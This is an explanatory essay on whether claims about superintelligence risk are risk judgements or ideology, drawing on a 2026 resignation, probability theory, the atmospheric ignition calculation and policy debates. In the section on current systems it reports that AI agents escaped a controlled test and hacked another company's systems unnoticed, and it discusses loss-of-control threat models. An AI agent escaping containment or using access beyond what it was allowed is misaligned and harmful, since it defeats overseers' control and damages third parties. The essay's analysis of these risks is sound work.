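# How beliefs about unbuilt future technologies are assessed as risk judgements or as ideology

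## Claims about technologies that do not yet exist

People often hold firm beliefs about whether an unbuilt technology is possible and when it will arrive, and they ask governments, investors and employers to act on those beliefs. Others then have to decide how to assess them. Such a belief may be a risk judgement, a claim about what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, which the person would revise in the light of evidence. It may belong to an ideology, in the descriptive sense of a connected set of beliefs and values that a group shares. It may well be both. People now argue about this most in the case of artificial intelligence (AI), and in September 2026 a resignation brought the argument to a very large audience.

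On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires general abilities from huge amounts of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his posts on X at length. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

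Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make an AI system do what its makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In a follow-up quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, AI that does not yet exist and would be far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. He expected it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors that do the same. Coxon was also worried about AI that has not been built. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he told CNN, as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

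Some people treated warnings of an AI doomsday as expert judgement, while others attributed them to ideology or salesmanship. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guessed that a "technological salvation ideology" was driving the companies. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) attributed the warnings to salesmanship. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

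The suspicion that worry about advanced AI is ideological has to do with the communities where that worry developed. Many people in the AI safety community, a loose name for the overlapping groups that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, came to the subject through two movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalism here means an online movement centred on the forum LessWrong, whose members try to correct the biases in their own reasoning and have discussed dangerous AI for many years. It has little to do with the older philosophical doctrine of that name. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or time. Some are also longtermists, who believe that influencing the far future is a moral priority because far more people may live then than now. Longtermists therefore care a great deal about existential risk, which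 is a risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, finds these ideas closer to religion than to science. However, a person can belong to one of these groups and not the others, and can fear advanced AI without belonging to any.

### What exists in late 2026

AI is already very capable. Millions of software developers use it to write and debug code, and much of this work goes through agents. Newport describes an agent as an ordinary program running in a loop. The program sends a language model the goal and the current state, requests the next step, carries it out, records the result and repeats. Some agents run for days without supervision. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* reports that OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its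 models on the day Coxon resigned. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test that summer and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Whether any of this amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the definition. AGI usually means AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. Olson notes in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that the leaders of OpenAI and Nvidia say the software is now smarter than humans. Present systems come close to meeting a definition based on scores on difficult set tasks, but fall short of one that requires a skilled worker's reliability in every part of a job.

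Neither superintelligence nor a loop of self-improvement that runs without people has been built, although parts of the loop exist. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that no laboratory had announced a working version, but that Anthropic and OpenAI were automating some of their model development, and that Claude had completed an AI research experiment with minimal human input. Coxon remarked in a television interview on how little programming he had done himself. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* summarises Anthropic's August risk assessment, in which the company rated the risk of catastrophe from AI that does research on its own as low. The company added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before and saw early signs of a possible acceleration.

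A dependable method of alignment does not exist either. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan reports that both companies hope more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. That hope is also a belief about an unbuilt technology, so it raises the same difficulties as the fear.

### Five claims inside one belief

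Someone who "believes in" the danger of superintelligence may be asserting any or all of the following:

1. A superintelligence is possible.
2. Somebody will build one.
3. It will arrive within about ten years.
4. It would escape human control and kill people on a vast scale.
5. This prospect matters enough to justify slowing AI development now.

People accept some of these and reject others, quite consistently, and the evidence for one may be no evidence at all for the next.

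Judging whether such a machine is possible requires technical evidence about what the known methods can do, where they fail, and whether the failures shrink as models grow. Newport does not believe that agents built on language models, the technology now in use, can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven. He calls the outlook behind the opposite claim an ideology. But he also writes that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm", and wants the companies to stop strengthening agents that combine hacking tools with long unsupervised runs. This demand is not very far from the position of Coxon, who thinks a temporary ban on improving models may prove necessary.

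Whether anybody will build superintelligence depends on human factors such as budgets, laws and the behaviour of rivals, and no experiment on a model will settle it. Marks explained that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible competitors would otherwise get there first. Coxon was alarmed but called himself optimistic about the potential for coordination, though he did not think the world was on course to prevent a global race. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Someone certain that superintelligence is possible could expect such a ban to succeed and so deny that anybody will build it.

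Assessing a predicted date requires evidence about how fast measured abilities are rising and what might hold them back. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Olson that the bottlenecks on intelligence "will take years to solve" and that he doubts the rapid runaway that Anthropic's staff describe. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared worrying about such things to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, meaning that the problem could arise one day but is too distant to deserve attention now.

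A separate claim concerns what a superintelligence would do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to disaster, in which people either use a very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon resigned, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. His statement gives no date, and he could believe it even if he expected nobody to build superintelligence. Experiments on how current models behave when their goals conflict with their supervisors' would help assess it, as would general arguments about goals and power. The keenest enthusiasts disagree with the worried only on this claim. Kohout describes "accelerationists" who expect superintelligence just as confidently but think it will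 cure disease and bring abundance. Some of the public also separate capability from disaster. In an October 2025 YouGov poll that Android Central covered, 64% of Americans thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 11% thought the first likely but not the second.

The last claim is about value, and people could disagree about it even with perfect foresight. A longtermist counts the loss of all future generations, while someone who cares only about people now alive will find extinction terrible but not on the same scale. People can also think an outcome likely without giving it priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said that human extinction because of AI was likely and 6%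 named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as important, which leaves only about two percentage points who did both. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as a top issue.

A single probability doesn't show most of these differences. Researchers call the probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)", and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is an example. If superintelligence is the only route to the disaster, p(doom) is roughly the product of three other probabilities: that superintelligence is possible, that somebody builds it within the decade if it is possible, and that it kills everyone if somebody builds it. Two imaginary researchers who are both 95% sure that superintelligence is possible could both arrive at about 11%, one by putting the second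 and third probabilities at 90% and 13%, the other by putting them at 15% and 80%.

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.13 ≈ 0.11

0.95 × 0.15 × 0.80 ≈ 0.11

The risk from superintelligence can be estimated by multiplying the probability that it is built by the probability that it causes harm if built, and neither number measures how important the issue is. Two researchers can both arrive at 11% while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. If a laboratory built one tomorrow, the researcher who had expected it would raise the estimate to 13%, and the one who had not would raise it to 80%.

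### Why unbuilt technologies are hard to judge

People can estimate an aircraft model's crash risk from how many of its past flights crashed, but superintelligence has no such record because it does not yet exist. The absence of accidents therefore supports an estimate of 0% no better than one of 10%. Hinton told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", although he also thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%. When Huang complained that a figure is not scientific just because a scientist produced it, Hinton answered, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed. Both objections have merit, and Huang's also applies to his own estimate of 0%.

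The probabilities that worried people give are also less definite than they sound. Axios observes that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, also suggests that the figures are imprecise. The typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but the typical answer rose to 10% when the question specified loss of control over AI. Since loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, it cannot be a more probable cause than all the ways combined, so the wording of the question must have affected the answers.

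The design is also unknown, so a safety engineer can't start from a drawing, as usual, and ask which part will fail. Newport tries to supply a design. He reasons that Hubinger must mean an agent with hacking tools, few or no safety checks and days of unsupervised running time, and he proposes to stop making such agents more powerful. But Hubinger's stated worry is about a successor that AI systems would help to design, and nobody can yet list its parts. Newport's remedy and the limits he sees in today's agents apply to that successor if it is an enlarged version of them, but may not if it works in some other way.

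Both sides draw on records of how existing systems behave. Newport mentions that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no incident of high severity. Coxon calls the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot. It is unclear how far either record applies to future systems, because the fear is about a model that could outsmart people, and by Coxon's own account present models are "not intelligent enough to outsmart us". A long run of good behaviour from systems that people can supervise is weak evidence about a system they cannot supervise, and a bad incident is also weak evidence if it happened because someone had removed the safeguards.

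Earlier warnings are no easier to assess. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball points out that Coxon and Hubinger said nothing new, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The lack of a catastrophe since then counts against anybody who predicted one by now, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that a superintelligence would be dangerous, because nobody has built one.

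Because there is so little to measure, listeners judge these claims by who is making them. Ball objects to the assumption that the people making the technology must know best. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls the warnings impossible to validate, but also calls it reckless to dismiss people who see models before the public does. Both positions are easier to defend for some of the five claims than for others. A pretraining researcher has seen how fast unreleased models improve, and so can help judge what is possible and how soon. That experience gives the researcher no special standing on whether governments will agree to a ban or how much weight to give to people not yet born.

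## What makes such a claim a risk judgement

Analysts still use a definition of risk that came out of the nuclear industry. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed that anyone analysing a risk has to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, cites them when distinguishing analyses that compute probabilities and consequences from assessments that conclude with an adjective, such as "small".

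Each thing that can go wrong is a scenario (s), to which the analyst attaches a probability (p) and a measure of damage (x). Kaplan and Garrick called this a triplet and defined the risk as the full set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Kaplan and Garrick described a risk by its scenario, probability and consequence. They objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. Under that formula, a one in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths equals a certainty of ten deaths, yet few people would regard the two situations as the same. A bare p(doom) is also a poor description of a risk, since it gives only the probability. Hubinger gave an outcome (the death of all humans), a probability (above 10%), a period (a decade) and part of a scenario, in which AI systems design their own successors. His claim therefore has the form of a risk judgement, and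 whether it is a good one depends on his grounds for the 10%.

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard, which they defined as a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. "Superintelligence would be dangerous" is a claim about a hazard. A claim about risk would also need to include how likely superintelligence is to do harm given the safeguards people will have in place, and those safeguards are still hypothetical too.

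No list of scenarios is ever complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear accidents published in 1975, said they worried most about the accidents its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding one more scenario, "other", and asking what probability it deserved. Each year that reactors ran without an unforeseen kind of accident was a reason to lower that probability. Even so, Garrick later named incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis, even for nuclear plants. The problem is much worse for superintelligence, because it has no operating record and "other" may well be the most probable item on the list.

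### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people should speak of risk only when they can measure the probabilities, as an insurer can, and otherwise of uncertainty. Andrew Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, later also considered whether people know and agree on the possible outcomes. He speaks of ambiguity when the likelihoods are fairly clear but people dispute the outcomes or their value, and of ignorance when neither the likelihoods nor the outcomes are clear. Claims about AI fall into all four categories.

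| Category | Likelihoods | Outcomes | A claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Clear | Clear | One of today's coding agents will cause a serious incident in its next 1,000 runs |
| Uncertainty | Unclear | Clear | People will lose control of a superintelligence within ten years |
| Ambiguity | Clear | In dispute | AI will harm society by taking over most office work |
| Ignorance | Unclear | Unclear | A machine that AI systems design will cause some kind of damage that nobody has yet imagined |

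Past runs of coding agents give a rate that holds as long as the agents and their working conditions stay the same. Nobody has such a rate for losing control of a superintelligence, although the event is fairly easy to describe. The claim about office work counts as ambiguity because two people could agree that the change is nearly certain and still disagree about whether it is a harm, and better forecasts would not resolve their disagreement.

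Most of the public dispute over extinction is about a claim in the second row. Knight would have said that such a claim has no measurable probability. It may still have a probability in some sense, because "probability" has two meanings.

### What a probability means and how to grade one

Probability can mean a frequency, the share of repeated trials in which something happens, or a degree of belief, a measure of how confident somebody is. Two engineers, Kaplan and Garrick, thought both schools of statisticians were right and were using one word for two ideas. They explained degrees of belief with a lottery basket holding coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A person about to draw one blindfolded has a certain confidence of getting number 632 or lower, and Kaplan and Garrick proposed calling that confidence "probability 0.632". Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 10% is as confident of extinction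 as of drawing number 100 or lower. This comparison gives the 10% a clear meaning even though extinction can happen only once.

A claim can have a clear meaning and still be poorly supported. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that when data are insufficient "there is nothing else one can do but use probability", and held that two rational people with identical information must assign the same probability. Having identical information is a very demanding condition, because the information includes everything else that a person takes for granted. Two AI researchers who have read about the same experiments may still differ in what they assume about intelligence, institutions or human nature.

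People can check degrees of belief by scoring many forecasts together. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will release a model by June, 30% that a bill will pass and 10% that two firms will merge. If only the model release happens, the squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the Brier score is about 0.047.

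[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)²] ÷ 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.047

Somebody who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25, so this forecaster did well. After a few hundred questions, a good score is unlikely to be luck.

The method doesn't work for extinction, because forecasts can be scored only if people survive. If humanity survives the decade, a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of extinction scores 0.01 on that question, and one who gave 0.1% scores 0.000001. The second forecaster gets the better score, but would get it in any decade that people survived, even if the danger had really been 10%.

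### A calculation made before the bomb existed

A risk can be assessed without a record of past accidents if the physics is good enough. Yiu (2020) recounts in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* that by 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer was considering the "terrible possibility" that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Several physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, worked on the problem before the first test in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculations in a 1946 report that also considered thermonuclear bombs, which nobody had yet built.

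The fear was about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. If two nitrogen nuclei collide violently enough, they can fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until more nuclei fused, and so on around the planet. But hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Most of this radiation escapes without heating the air nearby, because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away, so the physicists had to compare the two rates.

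Konopinski, Marvin and Teller understood the radiation well, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. They therefore deliberately exaggerated the danger, assuming in one version of the calculation that any two nuclei that met would react. They also assumed that the products of each reaction would deposit their energy on the spot, where it would do most to keep the fire going. Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. Yiu reports that at 11 billion kelvin fusion produced only a thousandth of the energy that the air lost, and that real bombs briefly reach tens of millions of kelvin. The margin narrowed at higher temperatures. Just above 10 million electronvolts, or nearly 120 billion kelvin, they found that the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but reaching that temperature would have taken bombs far bigger than any then under consideration. With bombs that big,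 collisions between electrons and light would have added to the losses.

The report gave no probability of catastrophe, and Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in it from which anyone could derive one. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they conceded a "distant probability" that it might burn in some more complicated way than they had analysed, and called further work highly desirable. The famous figure came later. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure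 up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When the American government asked for a new review in the 1970s, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory's *LLL comments on The Ultimate Catastrophe* confirmed that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction.

A good risk judgement need not include an overall probability. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller named a mechanism and the quantity that would determine whether it worked, made assumptions that erred towards overstating the danger, and admitted what they had left out. Their analysis was much more useful than the three-in-a-million figure, although that figure looked more exact.

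The same profession made a serious mistake eight years later. In March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, Castle Bravo. Its designers expected it to yield about 6 megatons, according to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), but it yielded 15. Their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. They were trying to predict a quantity, so an error of a factor of two and a half was a disaster. An error of that size in the ignition calculation would have made no difference at ordinary bomb temperatures, because the margin there was at least a factor of a thousand.

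The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that the physicist Max Tegmark had urged AI companies to make a similar calculation of the danger before releasing very powerful systems. His own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he wants the companies to calculate the "Compton constant", his name for the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. If Bethe was right about where Compton's number came from, the name is a poor choice.

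Nobody can yet do a calculation about superintelligence like the one about nitrogen. The physicists knew what the bomb was and what air contains, so they could work out an energy balance. Nobody knows how a superintelligence would be designed, and no theory of AI identifies a measurable quantity that has to exceed some threshold before people lose control. The physicists could also assume the worst about nitrogen and still find that the air would not burn. With superintelligence, the worst assumptions about its abilities, its goals and how fast it arrives make disaster certain, while the best assumptions rule it out. Bounds that wide are useless for a decision. Better theory might narrow them one day, but for now any figure between them is a degree of belief.

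### Allowing for a flawed argument

Even where a calculation is possible, its result depends on the argument being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument about it is sound. An expert who calculates a probability has really calculated P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters to everybody else has two parts:

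P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that even if it does, the chance of the catastrophe is only one in 1,000.

P(X) ≈ (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

That is one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Assuming that only one argument in 1,000 is flawed is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten papers in every 1,000 would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth before anyone knew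 about radioactivity. The model can leave something out, as happened with the Castle Bravo nuclear test. Or someone can make a mistake in the arithmetic or the units, which is how NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999.

Some safety assurances in particle physics have been too confident. Before the RHIC collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One group of physicists put the risk below two in 100 million over ten years and said the machine could run safely for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that the bound did not support this conclusion, since at that rate the experiment could very well destroy the Earth within that time. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the group's argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an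 error overall would be about 0.3%, far higher than the limit the group had put on the risk.

The physicists' argument had a flaw. They had inferred safety partly from the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays. But observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if planets were often destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year, but nobody knew that when the collider was switched on. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records a far smaller figure from the debate about a later machine, the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. A physicist's spoken estimate put the chance of a black-hole disaster there below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no argument yet made is reliable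 enough to support such a figure.

For AI the formula bears on both confident camps. Take somebody who has an argument that the risk is zero, like Huang. A listener who gives the argument a 95% chance of being sound, and who would otherwise put the risk at 10%, should conclude that it is about half a percent:

(0 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.05) = 0.005

Now take an argument that superintelligence would make disaster 99% certain. It has many steps, so the listener gives it a 60% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 5% without it:

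(0.99 × 0.60) + (0.05 × 0.40) ≈ 0.61

Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises an extremely low estimate and lowers an extremely high one. It moves each estimate towards P(X|not A), the probability the listener would give X if the argument failed, which the argument itself cannot supply. Two people can therefore find an argument equally convincing and still reach very different estimates, because they assign different values to P(X|not A).

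Ord and colleagues argue that this correction doesn't rule out every action, even if no argument is ever certain. Where no plausible mechanism exists, dropping a pencil seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel. They also recommend ways to reduce the chance of a flaw: independent groups should repeat the calculation, the argument should rely on several separate lines of reasoning, and a team of critics should try to demonstrate the danger while another team assesses it.

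### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further than asking for corrections and argue that governments should ignore forecasts of extinction. Both are computer scientists at Princeton, and they have no objection to such forecasting as an academic activity. They start from the political premise that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts, say, the open release of AI models therefore owes an explanation to those who lose by it, and on their view a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not enough. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify the number and find that all of them fail.

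An inductive estimate starts from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, who make up a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable class for extinction by AI. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but these are poor evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They concede that the difference is one of degree, since no event exactly matches its reference class. Their objection is strong against a single number for the whole chain of events but weaker against some of the steps, because governments have agreed to restrict weapons before and companies have raced each other to market. There is no comparable case for the most important step, which is whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves.

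A deductive estimate comes from a model of how the world works. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such estimates for only one existential risk, asteroid impacts, because scientists can use physics and thousands of observed small impacts to work out how often large ones happen. They contrast this with attempts to predict AGI from the number of computations in a human brain, which need much shakier assumptions and leave out loss of control altogether. They are right about this, and the ignition calculation is like the asteroid estimates. Shaky assumptions can be harder to see in a formal model. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps and got a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. The multiplication is deductive, but its inputs are still judgements, and Bates stressed that they are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

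The remaining method is subjective estimation, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more. They also doubt that a good record on other questions, such as elections, shows skill at predicting extinction. To show how hard such skill is to test, they compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster is less accurate and could overstate one-in-a-million risks ten thousandfold. Yet if the events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to detect the difference with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with a Brier score. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating rare dangers is "simply empirically undetectable".

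That conclusion is too strong. An average score can hide errors about rare events because ordinary events dominate it. Scoring only the 1% forecasts would reveal the fault much sooner. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events and is right, about ten should happen, and the chance that none do is less than one in 20,000. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. So researchers could detect the habit by asking about enough rare events. They would still have to assume that someone who exaggerates the risks of floods and bank failures exaggerates the risks of AI in the same way, which brings back the problem of the reference class.

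Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates tend to be too high. They argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. They acknowledge that there are also reasons for underestimation but set them aside because, they say, the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

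### Deciding without a reliable number

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. People who wrongly dismiss a danger of extinction make a far worse mistake than people who wrongly take it seriously, so those who want to set the danger aside need the better evidence. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, and its engineers put it at about one in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their estimate. Price argues that rough expert judgements are all anyone has in such cases, and that they cannot be avoided when "doing nothing" also has consequences.

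Kaplan and Garrick made a similar point about the critics of nuclear power. They argued that an incomplete risk analysis was no reason to give up reactors, because the risk analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. Similarly, a government that declines to estimate the danger of AI must still either restrict development or allow it. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a choice themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader pointed out in a comment under their essay that uncertainty applies to both policies. Saying which of two policies is more dangerous takes less knowledge than estimating the danger of each, but it is still a judgement about likelihood and needs grounds.

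An obvious weakness of Price's principle is that even a minute probability seems to justify any sacrifice if the outcome is bad enough. Somebody could then block any project by imagining a sufficiently terrible result. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from minute. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept this reply, because they consider those probabilities baseless.

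Part of the disagreement goes away once people ask which decision they are facing. In a comment on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, a doctoral researcher proposes to begin by working out how high the risk would have to be to change a particular decision. Suppose a safety rule would halve the chance of a catastrophe and would cost one ten-thousandth as much as the catastrophe itself. On a simple comparison of expected costs, it is worth having if the risk is above 0.02%:

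cost ÷ reduction = 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002

Someone who believes in a 1% risk and someone who believes in a 10% risk should then both support the rule, without having to settle their disagreement. If the rule costs 2% as much as the catastrophe, the threshold rises to 4%, and only the second person should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a wide range of estimates, which for cheap measures is close to what Price would want. Their criticism is strongest against expensive measures that would be justified at one plausible figure but not at another, because nobody can defend choosing one figure over the other well enough. A government must still judge whether the danger is large enough to act on.

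In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for such events can be useful to policymakers despite these problems. One advantage is that a forecaster who gives probabilities for several nearer events can turn out to be wrong, whereas "AI could be dangerous" is compatible with almost any future. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI's economic effects and of its performance on well-chosen tests.

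A claim about an unbuilt technology counts as a risk judgement to the extent that the person who makes it:

- names an event and a period, clearly enough for others to tell whether it has happened;
- describes at least one way it could come about, and leaves room for ways nobody has thought of;
- gives a likelihood, a range or a bound, and explains whether it comes from past cases, a tested theory or personal judgement;
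- keeps the question of how bad the outcome would be apart from the question of how likely it is;
- allows for the chance that the argument is wrong, whether it points to danger or to safety;
- can name findings that would raise the estimate and findings that would lower it, and changes it when they appear.

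## What it means to call a belief ideology

As Eagleton recounts in *Ideology* (1994), the French aristocrat Destutt de Tracy coined the word "ideology" in a prison cell during the Reign of Terror, as the name for a science of how people come to have their ideas. He and his colleagues hoped to free people from superstition. Napoleon, who found these "ideologues" a political nuisance, called them dreamers and windbags and blamed them for his defeat in Russia. In everyday speech the word is still mostly an insult, but scholars also use it simply to describe what a group believes. So when Newport guesses that an ideology of technological salvation drives the AI companies, he could be describing what their staff have in common or criticizing it.

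Two imaginary people disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of a superintelligence within ten years. One is an AI safety researcher who came to the subject because university friends took him to a reading group, and most of his friends now work in the field. He puts the chance at 10%. The other runs a company that sells AI agents, and she earns more the faster its customers deploy them. She puts the chance below one in 10,000 and calls the worry science fiction. Each thinks the other's view is ideological.

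### Ideology as a description

In the widest descriptive sense, a group's ideology is everything its members think, value and habitually do. The philosopher Raymond Geuss, in a 1981 chapter that Eagleton reprints, includes beliefs, concepts, attitudes, works of art and even gestures. Every group has an ideology in this sense, so saying that a group has one is neither praise nor criticism. But this definition also covers trivial beliefs, such as a laboratory's opinions about its canteen. Geuss therefore lists features that distinguish the more important beliefs. Many members share these beliefs, connect them with one another, act on them and do not easily give them up, and the beliefs concern central matters of life such as death and work. All these features are matters of degree.

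Both imaginary people hold beliefs like that. The researcher and his friends connect the danger of superintelligence with the value of future generations, and several of them chose their careers because of it. The executive and her fellow founders connect their confidence with other beliefs, such as that markets correct mistakes and that people who predict disaster have usually been wrong. None of this is evidence for or against what either of them thinks about superintelligence.

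People who want things to stay as they are may not notice that they have an ideology. The American sociologist Daniel Bell defined a "total ideology" as a set of beliefs, "infused with passion", that seeks to transform a whole way of life. Geuss objects that this definition makes it too easy for people who don't want radical change to deny having an ideology. He describes a neutral alternative, in which an ideology combines a programme of action with an explicit theory of how society works. A researcher who campaigns for a pause in AI development may well have both. An executive who opposes new rules because she believes economies do best without them also has both.

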